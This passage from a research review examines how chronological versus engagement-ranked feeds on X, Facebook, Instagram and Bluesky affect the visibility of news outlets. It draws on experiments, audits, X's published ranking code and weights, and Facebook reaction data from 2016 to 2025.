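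The evidence on reliability is weaker. According to the abstract, the ranked news was slightly more reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study is not good evidence that ranking showed people more accurate news. The study scored whole outlets, so it can't show whether ranking favored an outlet's more reliable articles.

Participants liked, reposted or replied to news posts about as often in both weeks, even though they saw fewer of them in the ranked week. Ranking may have kept the news posts they were most likely to respond to. But they responded to under 2 percent of all posts, and news posts were rare, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

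Participants were about equally satisfied with the chronological feed (3.23 out of 5) and the ranked feed (3.21). They were more satisfied in the first week (3.38), when they could choose between the feeds and 43 percent used both.

### Twitter's own control group

Twitter's own randomised experiment was much larger. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, had a control group of nearly 2 million daily active users with chronological feeds. Accounts stayed in their group from 2016, or from the day they joined, so the two groups had years to build up different follow lists. The comparison therefore includes some of the slow effects that a seven-week experiment would miss.

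The researchers followed 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Every party reached more people under ranking. In six of the countries, the main party on the right gained more than the main party on the left. In Britain, the Conservatives' amplification was 176 percent and Labour's was 112 percent. Some individual politicians lost readers, while others gained up to 400 percent.

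News gained much less. Links to sources that AllSides rated as left-wing had an overall amplification of 12 percent, with BuzzFeed at −2 percent and Vox at 16 percent. Fox News and the *New York Post* had higher amplification than other sources with similar ratings, while the *Los Angeles Times* and Breitbart had lower. Partisan sources generally gained more than those in the centre, though the pattern was somewhat different with Ad Fontes ratings.

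The real effect of ranking may have been larger than measured. People in the ranked group could switch their phone app to newest-first, and the researchers still counted them as ranked. Such switching would bring the two groups' results closer together.

### Why news links gained while news accounts lost

These gains seem to contradict the paired audit in which Milli and colleagues found that news outlets lost more places than any other accounts. But Milli and colleagues counted posts by an outlet's own account, while Huszár and colleagues counted any post that linked to an outlet's articles.

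The researchers had the outlets' usernames and could have measured those accounts directly, but they tracked links to articles instead, partly because outlets use their accounts in different ways. The data held about 100.6 million posts linking to 6.3 million articles, or about 16 posts per article. Unless outlets posted every article many times, nearly all those posts must have come from other people. The 2020 results therefore don't show that the newspapers' own accounts gained visibility.

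That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 browser experiment also counted links to news sites no matter who posted them, and their share of what people loaded fell by 71 percent. Huszár and colleagues instead counted people who saw at least one link on a given day, without adjusting for how many posts each person looked at. People with ranked feeds tend to look at more posts, so more of them could see a link even if links made up a smaller share of their feeds.

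Suppose someone using a chronological feed looks at 100 posts a day, and one in 100 carries a news link. Their chance of seeing at least one link that day is 63 percent. Someone using a ranked feed looks at 200 posts a day, but only six in 1,000 carry a news link, and their chance is 70 percent. By the 2020 measure, ranking amplifies news links by about 10 percent, even though they make up a 40 percent smaller share of the feed.

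The numbers are invented, but the browser experiment produced a scrolling gap of about this size. Huszár and colleagues don't report how much each group scrolled in 2020, so we can't tell from their paper how much of the 12 percent came from heavier use.

Ranking also changed between 2020 and late 2023, and it may have demoted links more by the end of that period. But Bandy and Diakopoulos's early audit had already found fewer links in ranked feeds by 2021, so a later change isn't needed to explain the conflict. The results probably conflict mainly because the researchers counted different things. News articles could reach slightly more people under ranking in 2020 while the outlets that wrote them lost much of their own space in the feed.

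### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, Meta let academic researchers change the feeds of consenting users on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of these users to newest-first feeds for three months. The users who were moved spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there.

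The chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, people saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs, and more posts from politically moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. The switch to a chronological feed did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

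Political content includes posts by friends and campaigns as well as publishers, so these results don't show whether news outlets gained or lost visibility. They do show that a chronological feed can give more space to unreliable sources. The simple share formula would predict this if unreliable publishers on Facebook posted often, since a chronological feed doesn't rank them lower. It would also happen if Meta's rules were reducing those publishers' visibility in the ranked feed.

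In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had changed its ranking during the study. If a temporary change pushed down unreliable sources, the ranked feed would have been cleaner than usual, and the experiment would have overstated how much more untrustworthy content people see when they leave Facebook's normal ranking. The comparison with the chronological feed would still be right for those three months. Gauthier and colleagues cite the letter and accept that X could also have changed its algorithm in the summer of 2023 without their knowing.

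Milli and colleagues point to a separate limit. Guess and colleagues changed what some people read, but the people and organisations posting were still writing for ranked feeds. If Facebook dropped ranking for everyone, publishers could post more often, because a chronological feed rewards that directly, and commentators might see less point in provoking replies. An experiment on readers can't measure either response. The same limit applies to both experiments on X and, to a lesser extent, to Twitter's control group, whose members followed accounts that were competing for attention in everyone else's ranked feeds.

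A companion experiment from the Meta project helps explain how news reaches people through other accounts. Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, describes this group as a random subset of 23,000 users.

According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, political news fell by more than half in feeds without reshares, while political content as a whole fell by nearly 20 percent. Content from untrustworthy sources, which made up 2.6 percent of Facebook feeds on average, fell by 30.6 percent. People whose feeds had no reshares also knew less about the news.

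More than half of the political news in a typical ranked Facebook feed in 2020 seems to have depended on someone resharing it. Huszár and colleagues found something similar on Twitter, where the outlets' own accounts supplied a small part of the views. An outlet's reporting can still circulate through other people's shares when its own account is nearly invisible.

### Experiments on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outside researchers build and run their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

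Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the three designs. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, in the style of X and Meta. The second showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked "super-posters" lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-ranked feed raised moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it.

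The third feed is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing what happens when a ranking system holds back the busiest accounts. It showed less from the accounts that engagement ranking usually over-amplifies, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, an article from Northwestern's business school. Brady's description implies that some frequent posters gain from engagement ranking, whereas news outlets that post frequently lost heavily on Twitter and X. The theory of feed shares allows for both, since a furious political post probably has a better chance of being shown than a wire-service headline.

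After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did. Besides limiting frequent posters, the third feed changed how toxic and constructive posts ranked. Any of these changes could have made it more pleasant, so the result doesn't show that readers like the limits. The university acknowledges that Bluesky's users lean left, so people on other platforms might react differently.

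Researchers from Cornell University, the company Graze Social and elsewhere have registered a test of Graze's Trending News feed on Bluesky with the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for randomised trials. They want to know how much a news post's success depends on early luck. A post that gets a few likes in its first minutes rises in the feed, so more people see it and like it, whether or not it is better than the posts around it.

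The plan divides about 9,000 users into nine groups, or "worlds". Three worlds use a rule close to the feed's current one, which scores posts by their likes, replies and reposts and lowers the score as posts age. The other six divide a post's interactions by its views. Suppose a large outlet's post has 200 likes from 10,000 views and a small outlet's has 20 likes from 500 views. Counting likes ranks the large outlet's post first, but likes per view ranks the small outlet's post first, at 4 percent compared with 2 percent.

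Dividing by views makes new posts' scores unstable, because one like from two views is a rate of 50 percent. The researchers therefore smooth the rates, which pulls the scores of rarely seen posts towards the average. Three of the six worlds use more smoothing than the other three. Each rule runs in three worlds, so the researchers can see how differently the same post does under the same rule. They expect rules that spread attention more evenly to make it harder to predict which posts succeed.

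The trial could help interpret *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, which linked an author's history on a Bluesky feed to the exposure of identical posts but couldn't show that the history caused the difference. If a feed that counts total interactions turns early attention into lasting attention, the same post should do well in one of the trial's worlds and badly in another.

It will be less useful for comparing chronological and ranked feeds, because none of the nine worlds is chronological. The researchers use a separate chronological news feed only to estimate each post's quality from how often people respond to it there. They first planned to make the concentration of attention among outlets a main outcome. In June 2026 they revised the plan to focus on individual posts, but secondary analyses will still test whether any of the rules favours smaller outlets.

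The intervention was due to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026, and the AEA RCT Registry lists March 2027 as the end date for the whole trial. The researchers have not yet published results.

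## Ranking code and platform rules on frequent posters and links

A frequent poster can lose space in a ranked feed because readers are unlikely to respond to its posts, a rule limits how much of a feed one author can fill, or the platform holds back posts that link to other websites. Audits and experiments record only the finished feed, so researchers can't easily use them to tell these causes apart. They can do so by reading ranking code, at least for X, the only major social network to have published parts of its system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

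### What Twitter and X have published

Twitter released code for its ranked feed in March 2023, along with the weight it gave each kind of engagement. CSMaP pointed out that the code was incomplete without the trained models and the data behind them. The weights soon went out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already changed the file once since publishing it, and that platforms adjust such weights often. X released a second version of the code in September 2025, although Social Media Today writes that the company never updated the 2023 code despite Musk's promises. *Reference & Glossary*, an online guide to the code, compares the two versions.

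The January 2026 release covered a new system built around a model called Phoenix, and named many settings without giving their values. skills.sh, a directory of instructions for AI coding tools, reproduces the code's rule on repeated authors with its two parameters left blank, and notes that X withheld the step that normalises scores. In May, X (2026) added a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run.

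X published its ranking weights on 13 August 2026 in a release that made its public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels that might have limited the reach of their account or posts over the past month. The test covers a random group of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times that month.

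The August code still lacks the trained weights of the live model, the prompts for the AI classifiers that label posts, and some cut-offs in the moderation rules. Outsiders can't check that X's servers run the published code with the published settings. The code is good evidence of which rules exist but weaker evidence of how strongly each applies on a given day.

### The limit on repeated authors

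X's rule multiplies the score of each post by a factor that shrinks as the same author's posts pile up:

$$m(k) = (1 - f)\,d^{\,k} + f$$

Here $k$ is the number of posts by the same author that already rank higher, so it is 0 for the author's highest-ranked post. The decay $d$ sets how fast the factor falls, and the floor $f$ is its minimum. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), lists the August values as $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.25$. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the resulting percentages.

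| Post by the same author | Share of its score kept | Score it needs to match another author's first post |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 1.0 times |
| Second | 62.5% | 1.6 times |
| Third | 43.75% | 2.3 times |
| Fifth | 29.7% | 3.4 times |
| Tenth | 25.1% | 4.0 times |

The older code had the same rule. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a walk-through of that code, gives 100, 62.5 and 43.75 percent for an author's first three posts. It was last updated in November 2025, so those numbers could come from the September 2025 version rather than the March 2023 one. Either way, the switch to Phoenix doesn't seem to have made X stricter or more lenient towards prolific authors.

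How much visibility an outlet loses under the rule depends on how well its posts score before the rule applies. Suppose a post needs a score of 0.035 to reach a reader's feed, and an outlet has five candidate posts with equal scores.

| Score of each post before the rule | Posts shown without the rule | Posts shown with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.06 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

If each post starts with a score of 0.12, the fifth still scores 0.0356 after the discount and just qualifies to appear. At 0.06, the second post falls to 0.0375 and still appears, but the third falls to 0.026 and doesn't. At 0.03, the rule makes no difference because even the first post scores too low to appear. The rule therefore hurts accounts in the middle most, because their posts score high enough to appear at first but too low to keep appearing as the discount grows.

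The rule doesn't affect an author's best post, so on its own it would show each reader fewer Reuters posts without hiding Reuters from many readers altogether. But Reuters was missing from the ranked feeds of nearly everyone who had seen it in the chronological ones, so something else, most likely low predicted engagement, must have kept even its best headline out.

Phoenix, the learned part of the current system, can't replace the author rule. X explains that Phoenix scores each candidate post without any information about the others, so it can't lower the score of an outlet's fifth headline because four are already in the feed. It could still learn that a particular reader tends to scroll past that outlet's headlines, but that would lower the first headline's score as much as the fifth's.

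The penalty applies when two posts from the same account land in one ranking request, which can include posts from many hours earlier. The median post at the top of the 2023 ranked feeds was about 15 hours old. For someone who opens X once a day, posts published at nine, noon and three can all be in the same batch. Foreground Digital, which advises people to space out their posts, is right that the penalty applies only within a batch, but wrong that the posts must be minutes apart. Spacing helps more with readers who check often, because X filters out posts they have already seen and the outlet's next post starts again at full score.

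According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a step after the author rule reorders roughly the top 150 posts to spread out very similar ones. Newspapers that report the same event in similar words might compete with one another at this step, even if each posts only once.

### What each response is worth

In both the old and the new system, the score is a weighted sum of predicted responses. The weights have changed a good deal.

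| Predicted response | Older code | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Opening a link in the post | none | 0.2 |
| Copying a link to the post | none | 20 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reports these numbers as points per action, with a copied link worth 40 likes. But each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular reader will take the action, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that X sets the weights partly by how common each action is. Readers rarely copy links, so that probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the ranking.

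The cut in the reply weight should help outlets a little. In the invented example of how ranking works, a headline had a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a reply, while a commentator's post had a 4 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 0.02 percent chance of a block. Under the older weights, which gave −74 to negative feedback such as a block, the headline scores 0.024 and the commentator's post 0.140, about six times as much. Under the August weights, which give a block −31.2, the scores are 0.015 and 0.064, a ratio of about four. Opens now count too, so if 5 percent of readers open the story, the headline's score rises to 0.025.

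In July 2026, X made another change that works against outlets, boosting posts between people who follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier, then X's head of product, as saying the company had noticed that data on mutual follows was "missing from the algo". Without it, he said, the replies under people's posts had come to feel like a battleground full of strangers.

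In the August code, the reply weight for an original post rises from 5 to 20 when the author and the reader follow each other. A friend's post with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply would go from 0.07 to 0.22, or from about five times the headline's score to about fifteen times. Reuters doesn't follow most of its readers back, so its posts rarely get this boost. Because feed space is limited, every place a friend's post gains is lost by some other account.

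These August weights may no longer apply. Tom's Guide reported October changes meant to reduce the role of likes, reposts and replies, where commentators have the largest advantage over headlines.

### Posts from strangers, replies and reposts

Both versions of the code reduce the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by a quarter. Before the reduction, such a post needs a score a third higher than a followed account's to rank equally. This helps an outlet reach its own followers but makes it harder to reach other readers. According to X, the older system drew about half of its posts from accounts the reader follows.

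According to a comment in Twitter's 2023 code, the discount on strangers' posts should not apply when someone the reader follows reposts them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that in the August 2026 code, the discount factor of 0.75 also applies to replies and reposts by followed accounts, and only their original posts keep a full score. News travels widely through other people's reposts, so this change probably reduces an outlet's reach beyond its own followers.

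Both systems also remove duplicates, so if ten friends repost the same Reuters story, the reader gets it once. In the 2023 version, the original post took precedence over any repost of it.

X also moderates posts more strictly when showing them to people who don't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X skips when the reader follows the author. Some use classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also catch some innocent posts. X could therefore mistakenly drop a news post from non-followers' feeds while still showing it to followers.

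### Scores and labels attached to accounts

The older code included Tweepcred, which rated each user's reputation with a version of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* quotes code that assigns each verified account a fixed starting value of 100 and calculates a value for everyone else from things like follower counts. It says that Tweepcred gave verified accounts a hundredfold advantage, but the starting value doesn't show that their posts reached a hundred times as many people. In the audit recordings from February 2023, posts by verified authors made up a smaller share of the ranked feeds than of the chronological ones, which suggests otherwise.

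Twitter's 2023 code also scored accounts separately for each reader. If a reader clicked to see fewer posts by an author, the code discounted all of that author's posts for that reader. The multiplier was 0.2 two weeks after the click and rose steadily to 1 over the next 140 days.

Frequent posters are more exposed to this kind of penalty. Suppose a reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of clicking "see fewer" on any post. On average, the click would come after 200 days for an outlet whose posts the reader sees five times a day, and after about 19 years for a friend whose posts the reader sees once a week. The outlet would be under a discount much of the time and the friend almost never, even though the reader is equally likely to click "see fewer" on any one post from either.

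X says it has since removed every hand-engineered feature "and most heuristics" (rules of thumb) from the system. Its May 2026 outline mentions neither a reputation score nor this discount, though it does list filters for authors the reader has blocked or muted. Some rules still depend on the account. Each time X builds a feed, it can move one post up to around fifteenth place if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers, a limit that excludes national newspapers.

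Labels may now affect reach more than ranking scores do. X can label an account or post as spam, for example, and some labels limit a post's reach. Bell (2026) reports in Engadget that X was introducing a tool that shows labels while publishing more of its ranking code. The tool could in principle show an outlet whether X has limited its account. But it shows only labels, so an outlet with a clean record could still have lost most of its reach because of low predicted engagement.

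### Posts that link to other sites

Musk said in October 2023 that links get less attention on X because the algorithm tries to maximise the time people spend there, and people who click away spend less. In November 2024 he advised users to describe the story in the main post and put the link in a reply, saying that this discouraged lazy linking. Bier gave a different reason in October 2025, saying that when someone opened a link, the browser covered the post and people forgot to like or reply, so X had little evidence of whether the post was good. X was then testing a design that kept the post's buttons visible under the web page.

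The August code fits Bier's account better than it fits the idea of a direct penalty. Foreground Digital's list of the weights has no negative term for including a link, and opening one adds to the score. X adds 0.004 for each second a reader is predicted to spend on a post, and a reader who is certain to open the link adds as much as 50 extra seconds of reading. But someone who reads a headline for three seconds and leaves for the newspaper's website probably won't come back to like, reply or repost. A post that tells the whole story on X can get all of those responses.

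Phoenix learns from readers' past behaviour, so it could also learn that they generally ignore posts with links. Those posts would then do badly even though X had no link rule to publish.

The 2023 code contained at least one rule about links. CSMaP found that Twitter appeared to remove posts linking to competitors' sites, perhaps only when the reader didn't follow the author. Such a rule would affect someone promoting a newsletter on a rival platform, but not a newspaper linking to its own website. Some early readers of the code mistook settings in Twitter's search software for rules about the home feed. Solomon Messing, whose comments CSMaP reproduces, explained that those settings were for search results and for retrieving candidate posts, although Twitter had once used some of the same code to rank the timeline.

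The audits that found fewer links in ranked feeds support Musk's statement that links do worse, but they don't test it directly by comparing the same post with and without a link.

### Which ranking stage favours which posts

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a September 2026 study, rebuilt Twitter's 2023 system to find out which part helps posts from unreliable sources. According to the researchers, the early stages, which gather about 1,500 posts and narrow the pool, mainly determine the mix of candidate posts. The engagement predictions and their weighted sum then determine how much exposure each post gets.

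The researchers trace the advantage of unreliable sources to the final sum. Because it adds weighted predictions, a high chance of a like can make up for a low chance of a reply. With the 2023 weights, an increase of 27 percentage points in the chance of a like offsets a drop of one point in the chance of a reply. With the August 2026 weights, ten points are enough. A post can therefore rank well on quick reactions even if nobody is likely to reply.

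Researchers simulated engagement ranking on a collection of posts from the 2024 American election, judging each post by the credibility of the website it linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement on posts with low-credibility links and 46 percent on those with high-credibility links. Changing the ranking weights did little to close the gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. Holding back any post with too low a predicted chance of replies and quotes worked better. It shifted exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing exposure for mainstream ones.

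These results cover the reliability of sources and leave out how often an account posts. Every post the researchers classified contains a link, so the study can't show how adding a link affects a post. The study also relies on treating a reply as a sign of careful thought, whereas Epstein and colleagues treat it as a sign that a post annoyed someone. If they are right, the threshold would let through commentators who start arguments and hold back plain headlines that nobody feels the need to answer. The simulation showed no such loss for mainstream sources as a group, but the group average could hide a loss for wire services.

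### Facebook's rule on heavy sharers

X discounts repeated posts by any author. Facebook's best-known rule on frequent posting, from June 2017, demoted links that a tiny group of very active people shared much more than ordinary users did. Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, said these people shared huge numbers of public posts every day and were in effect spamming other people's feeds. Facebook's research had found that the links they shared tended to include clickbait, sensational stories and misinformation. Press reports put the threshold for this group at about 50 public posts a day.

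Facebook's demotion applied to individual links, such as a single article, and not to whole websites, publishers' pages, photos, videos or status updates. A newspaper's page could post 100 articles a day without triggering it, but even a publisher that rarely posted could lose reach for any article that the heavy sharers had taken up. Facebook was using flooding as evidence that a link was poor, rather than trying to keep one author from filling a feed.

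The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 that Facebook's integrity staff had proposed "Sparing Sharing", a plan to reduce the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. The staff argued that a person who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over the ranking than one who did so on 15, and that the most active accounts were more partisan and more likely to behave suspiciously. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of public policy, and other executives objected that the plan could hurt legitimate enthusiasts. People who spoke to the newspaper said Kaplan gave the example of a Girl Scout troop selling cookies. He didn't recall the example, but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

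The Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, approved the plan but cut its strength by 80 percent. The plan limited the influence of people who react often, whereas X's author rule limits people who post often. Engagement ranking can magnify the influence of both groups, and even under a strict rule for authors, a small, very active audience can still decide which of their posts do well.

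Meta also limits repeated authors, though it has published less detail than X. Facebook used to keep its feed from showing several posts in a row from the same source, but relaxed that rule in April 2015 for people who had run out of other things to see. Instagram said in 2021 that it tries to avoid showing too many posts in a row from the same person. Facebook (2020) described a similar approach for Instagram notifications, in which the system picks candidates from different authors when one author keeps turning up in the same session. Meta gave no formula for any of these rules, so outsiders can't work out how much reach an outlet's fifth post of the day would lose on Facebook or Instagram.

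## Observed reach of news outlets and other authors since 2021

Meta has published much less about its ranking than X has, so researchers have studied news on Facebook by following publishers' pages over many years. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) tracked 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. The outlets published 5.2 million posts in that time, and users reacted to them 7.9 billion times with a like or another button, such as "love" or "angry". The researchers also tracked 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the NBA.

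For much of this period, Meta was trying to show people less political content. Facebook announced tests in February 2021, extended the change to all users in July 2022 and tightened it in April 2023. Meta ended the policy in January 2025.

### Reactions to news on Facebook

Talaga and colleagues divided the nine years into 12 periods by looking for abrupt changes in the data, without using the dates of Meta's announcements. They then estimated how many reactions a typical post drew in each period. Their model allows for differences between outlets, so Business Insider, with almost half a million posts, doesn't dominate the results. They sorted the outlets into three groups by expert ratings of quality. These groups are relative, and the lowest includes Fox News and HuffPost.

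| Period | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality | All news | Non-news pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 – February 2021 | 4,896 | 1,485 | 1,896 | 2,397 | 4,438 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 3,405 | 1,105 | 1,532 | 1,793 | 4,272 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,749 | 908 | 1,047 | 1,185 | 6,385 |
| June 2023 – March 2024 | 677 | 524 | 395 | 520 | 7,879 |
| April – December 2024 | 1,345 | 560 | 337 | 633 | 7,691 |
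| December 2024 – February 2025 | 2,163 | 1,487 | 528 | 1,193 | 8,153 |

Reactions per news post fell by 78 percent between 2020–21 and 2023–24, while reactions to non-news pages rose by 78 percent. Low-quality outlets lost 86 percent, high-quality outlets 79 percent and those in the middle 65 percent. The two steepest drops from one period to the next came in April 2022 and June 2023.

The 78 percent fall is measured from a peak, because 2020–21 included the pandemic and a presidential election. In the quieter two years before that, a typical news post drew 1,551 reactions. Measured from that level, the fall is still 66 percent.

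Reactions are a stand-in for views, which the researchers had for only some posts. Among those posts, views and reactions had a correlation of 0.79, with reactions explaining about 63 percent of the variation in views. Reactions are therefore a reasonable guide to which posts many people saw, but the correlation doesn't show that views per reaction stayed the same from 2016 to 2025. If readers became less inclined to react to news, reactions would have fallen faster than views. Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe (2021), in *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, studied 32 Australian outlets on Facebook and warned against treating engagement as a measure of reach, because their data didn't show how many people saw each post. They also said they couldn't attribute changes in engagement to any one factor, because users' habits, Facebook's ranking and newsroom strategies were all changing.

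### How much of the fall came from ranking

Talaga and colleagues attribute the fall to ranking, and they have good evidence against several other explanations. The outlets didn't post much less. High-quality outlets published about 300,000 posts in 2021 and 307,000 in 2024, low-quality outlets increased their output by 38 percent, and only the middle group cut back. Facebook's American user base didn't shrink, and the share of Americans who used it for news rose from 28 percent in 2021 to 32 percent in 2025. But these figures don't rule out that people spent less time on Facebook.

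Demand for news weakened a little. The researchers cite surveys in which interest in news fell by 7 to 10 percent in 2021, far less than the fall in reactions. They also found that the number of monthly visitors to some of the outlets' websites stayed fairly stable.

The drops match Meta's announcements only loosely. The researchers date the April 2022 drop to between 14 March and 22 May, and Meta announced the wider rollout on 24 May. The rollout could still explain the drop because, as the researchers point out, companies often deploy a change before or after they announce it. But the researchers also listed 399 announced changes to Facebook over the nine years, about one every eight days, so almost any break in the data would fall near one. The length of the decline is stronger evidence that ranking was responsible. Reactions to news fell from each period to the next between early 2021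 and early 2024, while Meta was introducing and tightening the policy.

The non-news pages are the most important check, since a general decline in Facebook use should have reduced their reactions too. Relative to those pages, news posts lost 88 percent of their reactions. This probably overstates the policy's effect, because feed space is limited and other posts fill the places that news loses. If some of those posts came from Netflix and the NBA, the policy also raised the baseline.

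The average non-news page also posted far less often, about five times a day in 2024 compared with about 60 for the average high-quality outlet. A stricter limit on repeated authors would therefore have hurt the news outlets and barely affected the non-news pages. The April 2023 change included a similar limit, which stopped Facebook from showing several political posts in a row.

The sports leagues would make a better comparison because some of them post as often as newsrooms. Dividing each page's posts by the number of days in the study gives its average posting rate.

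| Page | Posts a day | Median reactions per post |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | 150 | 54 |
| Reuters | 96 | 93 |
| New York Times | 65 | 502 |
| Fox News | 49 | 3,257 |
| Breitbart | 32 | 2,994 |
| NBA | 24 | 2,960 |
| Associated Press | 21 | 93 |

The Associated Press posted slightly less often than the NBA, but its typical post drew about a thirtieth as many reactions. Audience size explains part of the gap, since the Associated Press had only 1.5 million followers in April 2025. Reuters had more followers than Breitbart (7.8 million to 5.3 million), but its typical post drew about a thirtieth as many reactions as Breitbart's. Posting rate can't explain a difference that large. Readers evidently respond much less to wire-service headlines, and a system that predicts engagement would learn this about Reuters as easily on Facebook as on X.

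### A partial recovery in 2025

Reactions to news were nearly twice as high in the period after early December 2024 as in the one before, reaching about half their 2020–21 level. Talaga and colleagues link the increase to Meta's decision to end the policy and write that only low- and medium-quality outlets saw it.

Their estimates are less clear-cut. Reactions rose by 61 percent for low-quality outlets and 57 percent for high-quality ones, but neither rise was statistically significant. The medium-quality group, which includes CNN and the *Wall Street Journal*, had a significant rise of 166 percent. However, high-quality outlets ended up further below their old level, at 28 percent of it compared with 44 percent for low-quality outlets.

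Low-quality outlets had also started to recover in the spring of 2024, when their reactions doubled while the policy was still in force, likely because of the election campaign. The last period covers only nine weeks, which included Donald Trump's inauguration, and reactions to news did not grow significantly more than reactions to non-news pages. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence about ranking than the fall was.

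Right-leaning publishers were gaining before Meta changed its policy. Sherwood News' *Facebook's news feed takes a right turn* reports that the *New York Post* rose from 13th to ninth among the sites most widely seen through Facebook links between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Many of the most popular stories from such outlets had little to do with politics. Fox News's biggest story after the election, about a presenter's breast cancer diagnosis, drew 1.4 million interactions in three days. A rule against political content should have had little effect on a story like that.

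### Visits from social media

People react to posts on Facebook, but an outlet can show its own advertisements or sell subscriptions only to people who visit its website. Facebook's referrals to publishers fell 50 percent in 12 months, according to the headline of a 2024 article in *Press Gazette*, a trade publication for journalists, which Talaga and colleagues cite. They also cite earlier figures in which other social platforms sent publishers a fairly stable number of visitors, so a general loss of interest in news is an unlikely cause of the fall.

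Referrals depend on both what a platform shows and what people click, and they can also fall when outlets post fewer links or more video. Outlets also differ in how much they depend on social media for visitors, as Bailo and colleagues found in Australia. A newspaper with many loyal readers could lose most of its Facebook referrals with little harm, while a site built around viral stories could close.

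Canada is an extreme case because Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there since August 2023. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The News Canadians Actually See* (2026) combines a survey of 1,518 people with nearly nine million posts by 856 Canadian news organisations on six platforms. It found that journalism had lost visibility across the major platforms in three years, while political influencers and other non-journalistic sources made up more of what Canadians see. Most Canadians still don't know about the ban, according to the Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026).

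Some of the influencers' gain is arithmetic. If news supplied a fifth of the posts in someone's feed and then disappeared, every other source's share would rise by a quarter, even if nobody posted more and the ranking stayed the same.

### Links with equal shares and unequal views

Two links can each have 1,000 shares on Facebook while one reaches several times as many people as the other. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) examined this gap using 130,448 widely shared links from January 2017 to October 2022. Meta supplied the data, which include views and an estimate of the political leanings of each link's audience.

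Links with more shares generally got more views, but those with intensely partisan audiences got fewer views for the same number of shares. Links from sources with higher scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on journalistic standards, got more. *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time* (Bruns, 2026), a media scholar's notes on a talk, gives averages of about 56 extra views per share and 28,700 per NewsGuard point. At those rates, a source rated 20 points higher would get about 570,000 more views, roughly as many as 10,000 more shares would bring.

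A low number of views per share doesn't necessarily mean that Facebook limited a link's reach. Suppose 50,000 people see a newspaper article and 2 percent share it, while 20,000 people see a partisan article and 5 percent share it. Both have 1,000 shares, but the partisan article has fewer views per share because its readers are more likely to share it. Large newspapers also have millions of followers who can see a link on the paper's page before anyone shares it.

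Giglietto and Marino recognise that partisan links might reach fewer people because they circulate in closed communities. They argue that such communities change slowly, so sudden changes in reach must come from the platform. Around the 2020 election, when Facebook introduced 63 emergency measures, the disadvantage for partisan links doubled and the advantage for high-scoring sources rose sharply. Facebook reversed the measures by March 2021, and Bruns reports that both the disadvantage and the advantage then returned to roughly their earlier levels.

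This is the most convincing part of the study, because the timing fits a known change in ranking and both effects changed as expected from the measures. But elections also change what people read and how eagerly they share it, so Facebook may not have caused all of the change in views per share. The data also cover links that anyone shared, so they can't show how much visibility an outlet's own posts gained or lost.

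Reactions to high-quality outlets on Facebook fell by 27 percent after February 2021, while reactions to low-quality ones barely changed. Some of this early loss could reflect the end of a temporary boost, although the drop is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Different links from the same user

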